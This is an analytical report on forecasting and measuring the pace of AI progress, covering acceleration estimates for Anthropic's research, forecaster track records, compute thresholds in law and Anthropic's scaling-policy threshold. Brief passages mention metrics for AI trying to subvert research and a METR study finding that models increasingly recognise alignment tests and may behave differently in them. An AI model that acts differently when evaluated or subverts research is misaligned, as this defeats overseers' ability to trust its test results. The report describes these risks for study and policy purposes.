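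That agrees with METR's finding that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". A company can still speed up a great deal if people supply the ideas and AI does most of the other work.

Bottleneck tasks limit this, however. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI speeds up at least 90% of the work, while a factor of 2 to 3 requires it to speed up only half to two thirds of the work. The Epoch AI result therefore fits Tadepalli's range better than Cotra's, unless researchers can make up for slow thinking by trying many more ideas. Anthropic's staff describe doing that, but it uses a lot of research compute, which strengthens Tadepalli's case in another way. The evidence favours a labour speed-up well above the factor of about 1.6 that outsiders assumed earlier in the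 year, but it doesn't establish anything near 10.

### Measurements that would help

Most of these disputes are about quantities that companies could simply measure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and what follows from it. Six of them bear directly on the pace:

| Metric | Question it would help to answer | Effort for the company |
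|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute | Did research compute grow faster as AI made researchers more productive? | Fairly low |
| Capital share of research spending | How much do labour and compute each contribute? | Fairly low |
| Number of researchers | Did hiring contribute to the acceleration? | Fairly low |
| How researchers spend their time | Which parts of the work does AI speed up? | Moderate |
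| Staff surveys | How does the perceived benefit change over time? | Low |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | How large is the real benefit? | High |

The other metrics include AI's performance on research tests, which companies can run fairly easily. Several track oversight issues, such as how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what permissions it has and how often it tries to subvert the research process. Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics, because each has weaknesses that others can offset.

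Data on how companies divide their compute would do the most to resolve the disagreement between Tadepalli and METR. A quarterly series starting before October 2025 would show whether Anthropic's research compute departed from its earlier trend, and by how much. The size of that departure is the $x$ in the formula for AI's share. The series would have to list compute for experiments separately from compute for AI agents that do research, because experiment compute is an input that labour needs, while agent compute is a form of labour.

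Researchers could then test the exponents against capital share, the part of research spending that doesn't go to staff. If a company spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's share of the budget equals its exponent. Barlark reports that METR's 80% would hold if labour's exponent were 0.9, but Epoch AI estimates that staff cost less than research compute. Taken at face value, that puts labour's exponent below 0.5 and AI's share even lower than Tadepalli's figure. But some of the compute runs AI agents, and counting it as labour would raise labour's exponent.

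Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements and gives current values for each: how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor them. The compute allocation figures cover only one point in time, so they can show whether anything sped up only once there are several of them, or if Anthropic adds figures for 2025.

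Companies are unlikely to publish everything, since compute budgets reveal their plans to competitors. For sensitive metrics, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but hide differences between companies, which may be large. METR's factor of two applies only to Anthropic, and no one has made a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google.

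## Which indicators have helped forecasters?

One way to judge an indicator is by whether people who relied on it predicted later results. Enough forecasts from 2022 to early 2026 can now be checked against outcomes. Most forecasts of capability underestimated the pace of progress, though several forecasts of coding benchmarks overestimated it, and the record on real-world effects is mixed.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

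| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four mistakes are related, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong. But the experts did better on every one.

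Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the rule either. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which made extrapolation easier than it is for AI.

### Forecasts for 2025

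At the end of 2024, the newsletter AI Digest began asking readers to forecast the state of AI a year later. The 421 participants were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the outcomes:

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
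| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

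The forecast error on Cybench looks almost three times as large as the one on SWE-bench in percentage points, but the two are about equally bad when measured in odds. The odds of success on Cybench rose 8.5-fold, while the forecast implied a threefold rise. On SWE-bench, starting from o3's score, the odds rose 1.7-fold instead of the forecast 2.9-fold. On a logarithmic scale, progress was nearly twice as fast as forecast on Cybench and half as fast as forecast on SWE-bench.

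Participants' reasons help explain both errors. Some didn't extend Cybench's trend, and many thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores. On SWE-bench, some expected companies to train their models hard for such a prominent test.

Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey's starting figure was out of date, as the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling that, the high end of the growth many participants assumed, gives only $19.2 billion.

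Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same mistake about revenue and was too optimistic on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3 raised the record from 2% to 24% about a week after Cotra's forecast. A jump like that can also lead people to forecast too high a score. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 15 people answered *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) with a median of 66%, far above the outcome.

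### Forecasts for 2026

Two later sets of forecasts have mostly turned out too low. One comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and the other is Cotra's list from January 2026. Todd (2026) graded some of the panel's answers, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. All the forecasts below are for the end of 2026.

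| Forecaster | Measure | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, 2025 | FrontierMath | 32% | 94% by September |
| Todd, 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Cotra, January | 50% time horizon | 24 hours | About a working week |
| Cotra, January | ECI record | 169 | 174 |
| Cotra, January | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | About $118 billion without xAI |
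| Panel experts, spring | 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
| Panel superforecasters, spring | 80% time horizon | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

Cotra's time-horizon forecast started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about 5 hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. In February, with ten months left, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, half the forecast, though the estimate was very uncertain. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra withdrew the forecast as much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. METR's new tasks indicate a horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6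 Astra, between Cotra's two forecasts. The second may therefore prove too high, though the tasks have changed.

The panel's forecasts went out of date even faster. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the survey opened on April 20, when the record time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected an eight-hour 80% horizon in 2030. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth of 50% horizons, the best models may already have reached eight hours.

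Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize calibre in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median panel expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026 and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, in November. Todd had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

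### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, dates its predictions, so its writers can compare the pace of real events with the scenario's. In the scenario, for example, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI, valued at $300 billion in April, reached $500 billion in October. The rise took about two months in the scenario and six in reality, so on this measure events moved at about one third of the scenario's pace.

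In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland (2026) estimated that overall progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was far behind the prediction, at 74.5% instead of 85%. Growth in compute was mostly on schedule, and OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Lifland averaged the results by category. Weighting each prediction equally gives 75%, partly because 7 of the 15 predictions concern compute.

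By August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the estimate to 70–90%. Some of the increase may have come from the group dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which were among the scenario's worst misses. AI's contribution to research speed was still far behind.

Three months later, that contribution was the measure furthest ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario reaches five months later. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for only 44% of the acceleration, the factor is nearer 1.4 and less surprising. AI may really have sped up a lot over those months, but the group also replaced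 its own estimates with METR's, so the two gradings aren't directly comparable.

### The forecast of a threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about a much larger speed-up. As METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* explains, they had to estimate the chance that effective compute $E$ would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024:

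$$\frac{E(t+2)}{E(t)} \geq \frac{E(2024)}{E(2018)}.$$

If effective compute grew tenfold a year in the earlier period, the survey question's threshold is a millionfold increase in two years. The survey defined growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to increase compute to match the later model with the earlier model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. A hypothetical panel of experts would decide whether the models matched by judging their economic value. No published index can settle the question directly.

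The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When METR asked them to suppose AI could beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. Supposing a high score on RE-Bench hardly changed either group's forecasts, because many already expected one. With so few participants, one or two different people could have changed these medians considerably.

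A threefold acceleration looks much more likely now. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of about two, relative to a baseline that starts in March 2024. The ECI's pace had also nearly doubled that spring, and multiplying the two factors gives a speedup of almost four over the earlier pace. Using METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers instead gives about 2.7, just short of threefold.

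This calculation assumes that each ECI point represents the same amount of effective compute, and ECI data from before 2023 are poor. The faster pace also has to start by January 2027 and last for two years. A probability well above 20% is reasonable, but the event hasn't happened yet.

### How the methods compare

Extending a benchmark's trend has worked best for forecasting capability scores. Cotra's ECI forecast did almost exactly this, adding one year's growth of 15.5 points to a record of 154. The record actually rose by 20 points, so the forecast missed about a quarter of the gain. Forecasts for individual benchmarks have been less reliable, with some too high and others too low.

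Forecasts that extrapolated time horizons have mostly been too slow, because forecasters gave too much weight to the long-run trend. How well *AI 2027* did depends on which curve is used for comparison. By the start of 2026, the 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the scenario's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the AI Futures Project's published chart, which contained an error. Time horizons also can't be used to tell when AI could replace programmers, because nobody knows what length of task that would take. For this reason, the AI Futures Project now relies more on uplift and revenue.

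Few capability predictions based on compute have resolved. Forecasts of compute itself have done well, but Lifland's main uncertainty is how much capability a given amount of compute produces. In February 2026, Lifland's best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5 needed a year earlier. ECI scores rose anyway, so a forecast based on the largest training run would have underestimated progress. *Situational Awareness*, an essay from 2024, used growth in compute and algorithms to predict human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as wrong, and four as open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that open models would fade, depends more on companies' strategies than on compute.

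Experts have usually underestimated the pace of AI capability progress, even when they follow AI closely. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt reports having expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, before reversing that view. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) reported that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one to two. Cowen was much closer, judging by the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question, compared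 with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

Company leaders, by contrast, were too optimistic about timing, according to Todd. When a leader promised something within six months, a better forecast was six to 18 months.

No method has consistently underestimated or overestimated the pace of real-world effects. Forecasters underestimated revenue and the help that models could give to people making biological or chemical weapons, but overestimated public concern. Most were right to expect little effect on GDP so far. The State of AI Report, which makes about ten predictions a year on research, business and politics, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The predictions aren't on a common scale, so the hit rate doesn't show whether they were generally too high or too low.

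### Common traps

Extending a trend can give a poor forecast if the trend is about to change. In early 2025, forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. Epoch AI's curve-fitting tests show that this problem remains, since curves that fit past data about equally well give very different forecasts. There is only about a year of data on the newest acceleration, yet Cotra notes that naively extending it, by assuming each speed-up causes the next, leads to a forecast of superintelligence within a year.

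The test can also change before the deadline. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so the 94% score is on a different version from the one people forecast in 2025. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories, which left a question in the 2025 survey without an answer. Cotra knew in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour time horizon accurately.

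Question wording also causes errors. The Forecasting Research Institute explains in a note to *Introducing LEAP* that it revised its report on the first panel survey because one question had asked participants to predict the panel's later opinion. That prediction can differ from a participant's own forecast, so someone who is 90% sure of moderate progress may still expect a third of the panel to call it slow.

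Grading forecasts before their deadline makes forecasters look too pessimistic. If someone predicts a score of 50% by December, a score of 60% in June already shows that the forecast was too low, but a best score of 30% in June doesn't show that it was too high, because models can still improve by December. Todd's October grading has this bias, though some of the misses are far too large for it to explain.

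Finally, an analyst who already knows the outcome can choose the series that fits it. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, and got a median date of February 2027 for an AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff. But that acceleration was in the top 4% of the model's predictions, so the model itself may be wrong. They looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but several use the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker than it looks.

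### What a forecaster can justify now

For a capability index a year ahead, the best starting point is the recent trend, allowing for the pace to be off by a factor of two. Epoch AI's September trend reaches an ECI of about 182 in November 2027. Adding a year's growth at the pace of Anthropic's internal index, 29 points, to Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 gives 203. The higher figure assumes that the two scales are comparable and that the public record will rise at one company's pace. The lower figure leaves out the evidence that progress accelerated in 2026. For single benchmarks, forecasters should extrapolate the odds instead of the percentage and check that scores still have enough room to rise.

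Revenue forecasts need wider ranges. Simple growth rates were too low by half in 2025, but they can also be too high, as OpenAI's flat sales this autumn show.

Dates for the automation of AI research have no track record at all. The AI Futures Project's simplest method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. With a current uplift of $U_0$, a target of $U_1$ and a doubling time of $d$, the wait is

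$$d \log_2\frac{U_1-1}{U_0-1}.$$

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated a current uplift of 2 for programmers, with a doubling time of 5 months. He also estimated that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI once uplift reached 20. These estimates put that point 21 months away, in about May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, shortens the wait to 15 months. If current uplift is instead 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, the wait is 44 months. A forecaster can therefore defend a substantial probability for 2027, but a confident forecast for any single year would depend on estimates of uplift, which nobody has measured well.

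## Which indicators do laws and company safety rules use, and do they work?

A forecaster can give a range of dates, but a regulator has to decide whether a rule applies to a particular company or model. Lawmakers have therefore mostly chosen simple numbers. These are the main rules as of December 2026:

| Rule | Who it covers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on "systemic risk" | Developers of general-purpose models, presumed risky above $10^{25}$ FLOP of training compute | Duties began August 2, 2025; enforcement began August 2, 2026 |
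| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Compute and revenue tests like California's | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Companies that signed it | Signed September 29, 2026; voluntary |

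Exceeding the EU figure creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the figure, based on criteria that include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Unlike the automatic test, which uses only an input, these criteria also cover outputs and outcomes.

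In California, frontier developers of any size must publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework that includes their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The revenue test spares small companies the cost of these extra duties, but revenue is a poor indicator of danger because a start-up with billions in funding and no products could train a model as powerful as a large company's. The test is also based on the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company growing twelvefold a year, as Anthropic recently did, could be far above $500 million for months before the extra duties begin.

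The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), so the term in the White House accord's name doesn't indicate a level of capability. Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). These steps depend on signatures and dates, so nobody has to measure a model to apply them, but a new developer isn't covered until it signs. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the AP's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

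### Why lawmakers chose compute

Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because they have to reserve the chips. The EU can therefore require them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training hasn't finished and the final model can't be tested yet. For example, if 100,000 chips perform $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 100 days, the run passes the EU threshold on its third day and the American one after about four weeks.

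Compute is also harder to dispute than capability. Two honest evaluators can get very different scores from the same model by giving it different tools or token limits, but they should roughly agree on how many operations a training run took. Usually only the developer has the records, so a regulator still needs the power to demand them.

The main objection to compute thresholds is that developers can train more capable models with the same amount of compute every year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which is near the low end of the estimates, a capability that took $10^{25}$ FLOP when EU negotiators agreed on that threshold in December 2023 takes about $4 \times 10^{23}$ now. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold however good its training methods are.

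Training compute also excludes the compute used to run the model. A model can make up for less training by using more tokens when it answers, so two models with the same score could fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Distillation creates a similar gap, because the EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data but not the compute used to train the larger model that generated it.

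Defenders reply that the threshold is only a first filter. It identifies developers who should test their models and report the results, which can then determine what happens next. Including a harmless model creates some paperwork, which is tolerable. Missing a dangerous one is worse. The EU can correct that mistake by designating the model, but California's law has no equivalent power.

Governments can also revise their thresholds. The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

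Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. Lawmakers who want to catch models that could help a novice build a weapon need it to keep covering the same capability, so a $10^{25}$ threshold would have to fall threefold a year, to about $10^{24}$ after two years. For those who want to watch only the few leading companies, it would have to rise with the largest training runs, about fivefold a year, to $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ over the same period, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

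### Anthropic's rule about pace

None of these compute thresholds would reveal that AI research was speeding up. The rules meant to do this come from the companies' safety frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

The most detailed pace rule is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company can meet its threshold for automated research in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is an acceleration that meets three conditions:

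- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would make in two at the baseline pace. The baseline takes account of both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It is plausible that automating research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
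- If the trend continues, it is likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

This is much stricter than doubling what each researcher gets done.

Whether progress crosses the threshold depends as much on the baseline as on the current pace. Anthropic's internal index has been rising by about 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times its earlier pace and just short of the threshold. It would be 3.6 times the baseline if that were the 8 points a year that Epoch AI found on its public index before spring 2024. The rule requires the fastest earlier pace as the baseline, so that a slow period can't make ordinary progress look like a breakthrough.

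But the same requirement creates another problem, because it could raise the threshold. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 came from factors other than AI. If it counted that period as progress without much help from AI, the baseline would rise. A hypothetical baseline of 20 points a year would put the threshold at 40, well above a pace of 29.

The second condition is easier to meet. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, while Tadepalli's argument implies 44%. Either share could reasonably count as a substantial part, so applying the threshold doesn't require settling which is right.

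### Was the threshold crossed?

Anthropic's public position changed quickly, partly because the company was preparing to sell shares. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) updated the document that US law requires before a public offering. The table's account of the dispute comes mostly from Zinner's comparison of the documents.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
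| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of 2 |
| November 2 | Anthropic's amended filing | The company might meet the threshold imminently |
| November 5 | METR | Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by July 15 |
| November 6 | Cotra | Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already |
| November 9 | Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model probably did not meet it |
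| November 10 | Anthropic's second amended filing | The company had met it |

METR based its view of the August report partly on the figure of 1.97 from the private version. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". However, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15. Cotra's conclusion is about October and relies on METR's public findings.

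The last two statements in the table are compatible because Anthropic based its November 10 determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It didn't specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from discussing forecasts for future models, among other evidence, so outsiders can't assess this part of the determination.

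It makes sense to let expectations count, because if Anthropic had to wait for a full year at double the baseline pace, it would already have made two years' worth of progress by the time the rule applied. The version in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which requires five times the trend for three months, would apply only after 15 months' worth of progress. Anthropic acknowledged this danger in its filings, warning in October that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards and adding a week later that this had already happened.

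Nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's index, taken at face value, implies a roughly 40% chance that the true factor was at least 2, and the choice of analysis adds further uncertainty. A rule with a single cut-off will always produce arguments like this when the pace is close to the cut-off. A series of steps would help, for example more outside access at a factor of 1.5 and stricter security at 2, because less would depend on any one decision.

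### When a company measures itself

Anthropic writes the rule, chose the baseline, designed its version of the index, holds the data and decides whether it has met the threshold. In April, after readers found the definition of a doubling unclear, Anthropic reworded it and called the change a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy. That may well be right, but a company can't credibly be the only judge of whether a change to its own rule is minor.

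Outside review helps only as much as the company allows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Anthropic redacted far more of the later assessment of acceleration. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, could have requested an external review of the August report but hadn't.

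Earlier reviews show that outsiders can find gaps in a company's argument even when they agree with its conclusion. METR agreed with Anthropic's February risk report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. The report's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. That possibility is now the basis of the November determination.

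Anthropic declared the threshold met, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it would always find a reason not to. But its incentives are mixed, because crossing a safety threshold may bring new costs while faster progress may attract investors. The announcement appeared in a securities filing, and Zinner found no separate one in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so securities law may have done more than the safety policy to make the decision public.

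Anthropic also decides what happens when the threshold is met. GovAI notes that the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. At the threshold, the company plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. In the November 10 filing, it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

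A rule like this would be easier to trust if the company published the baseline and the exact version of the index in advance, an outside body calculated the result, and the rule specified what happens if the data are ambiguous. Mowshowitz goes further and supports having Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report and the evidence behind it.

### Limits based on prediction error

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss (a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training) and other measurements. They would cross each limit only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their trends, which Kaplan,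 Anthropic's chief science officer, notes is unusual.

Such a limit would fix one weakness of compute thresholds, which don't capture the improvement when a better algorithm lets a developer reach a lower loss with the same compute. Developers can also predict loss from smaller training runs, so they would know when they were about to reach a limit.

But pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the stage that turned ordinary language models into reasoning models. A limit on loss alone would have missed much of the acceleration that began in 2024. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Comparing different companies' models would also require an agreed set of test text that no model had seen in training, because some texts are easier to predict than others. Loss could still be one of several measurements, as Pachocki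 proposed.

### Measurement by public bodies

Governments can use indicators other than companies' own figures. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* sets out nine indicators based on human abilities such as language, social interaction and creativity. Each has five levels, from level 1, which covers problems that AI has already solved, to level 5, where AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. Thirty computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts helped develop the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them.

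Because human abilities change little, the OECD doesn't need to replace its scales whenever models master a benchmark. Policymakers can also compare the levels with what different jobs require. But many of the abilities have no formal tests, so experts have to rely on their own judgement for those.

The OECD's indicators are too coarse to measure pace. The levels aren't evenly spaced, so if AI moves up one level in each of two years, nobody can tell whether it progressed equally in both. It could also improve a lot without reaching the next level. The first ratings describe AI in November 2024, before most of the current acceleration. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026, along with a monthly survey of experts, but even yearly updates would be slow for a measure meant to give warning.

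The UK's AI Security Institute is better placed to notice a sudden change because it tests new models itself and measures specific dangers. Its estimated doubling time for cybersecurity tasks fell sharply between November 2025 and February 2026, which gave people who defend computer networks a useful warning that didn't depend on a developer's own evaluation. However, developers give the institute access to unreleased models voluntarily, and a government that wants a reliable series of measurements has to keep paying for harder tests as models master the old ones.

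### Reporting internal scores on a schedule

In an interview summarised by Mogensen and Stockton in *Beyond benchmarks*, Cotra proposes that companies report their models' highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, for example every three months, so that release delays don't hide progress. The reports would cover important capabilities such as software engineering and cybersecurity, whether or not the company planned to release the model.

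A company could hide progress by testing its best model with a low token limit or poor tools, so the schedule would have to specify the tests, the token limits and the kinds of models covered. An outside evaluator could repeat a few of the tests. The commercial harm from publishing the scores seems manageable, since Anthropic let METR include unreleased models in its public chart, and a score reveals far less about how to build a model than the training details that Anthropic redacted.

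Cotra also wants to know how much authority companies give to AI. One measure is the share of a company's code changes that are mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. This is more informative than the share of code that AI writes, because a person who checks every change can still slow or stop the process. Anthropic has proposed similar public measures.

Some of this information may be too sensitive to publish. Companies could send it to an independent organisation that publishes industry totals, but Mogensen and Stockton report that Cotra doubts this would provide real anonymity, because there are so few frontier companies. Companies could instead report to a government agency, much as banks give confidential data to a central bank. California already has a limited version of this. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal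 use.

Cotra thinks public disclosure would work better than reporting only to a government agency. A small agency might lack the staff to interpret the evidence quickly, or the credibility to persuade others to act on it. Cotra compares this to fighting COVID-19 with only governments able to see the data on its spread. The case for secrecy is strongest for details that would help competitors move faster, so companies could publish test scores and oversight figures while disclosing compute budgets and research methods only to the agency.

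### An indicator for each purpose

Regulators make several kinds of decisions, and each needs a different indicator:

| Purpose | Decision | Suitable indicators | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which developers must test and report | Training compute, with power to designate others | Missing a small but dangerous model |
| Early warning | When to inspect more closely | Internal scores, research compute, AI's role in research | Too many false alarms |
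| Emergency action | When to restrict or stop a model | Tests of specific dangerous capabilities, serious incidents | A test that misses what the model can do |
| Economic policy | When to change taxes, benefits or training | Productivity, adoption, employment, tests of paid work | Responding too late |

A rough indicator is good enough for deciding what a rule covers if the first duties are light. Total research compute would be useful alongside the size of the largest training run, because it also includes experiments.

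An early-warning system can't be fast without raising some false alarms. Ho and colleagues' detection method raises many, which would be tolerable if each one led only to an inspection, but not if it automatically shut down a data centre.

The case for emergency action depends on what a model can do, not on how quickly it gained that ability. A model that can carry out a major cyberattack is dangerous even if progress has since stopped, so the trigger should be a test of that ability or evidence that it has already caused harm. Such tests need constant checking, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In a study METR published in November 2026, recent models were increasingly able to tell tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) from tests of capability, often because the setting looked fake.

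Economic policy can usually wait for better evidence. A government deciding whether to expand unemployment benefits needs to know how many people are losing work, and it can't learn that from rising benchmark scores. But new training programmes take years to set up, so officials also need some indication of which jobs AI may soon be able to do. The OECD levels and tests of paid work can help, provided officials don't treat a high score as a forecast of job losses.
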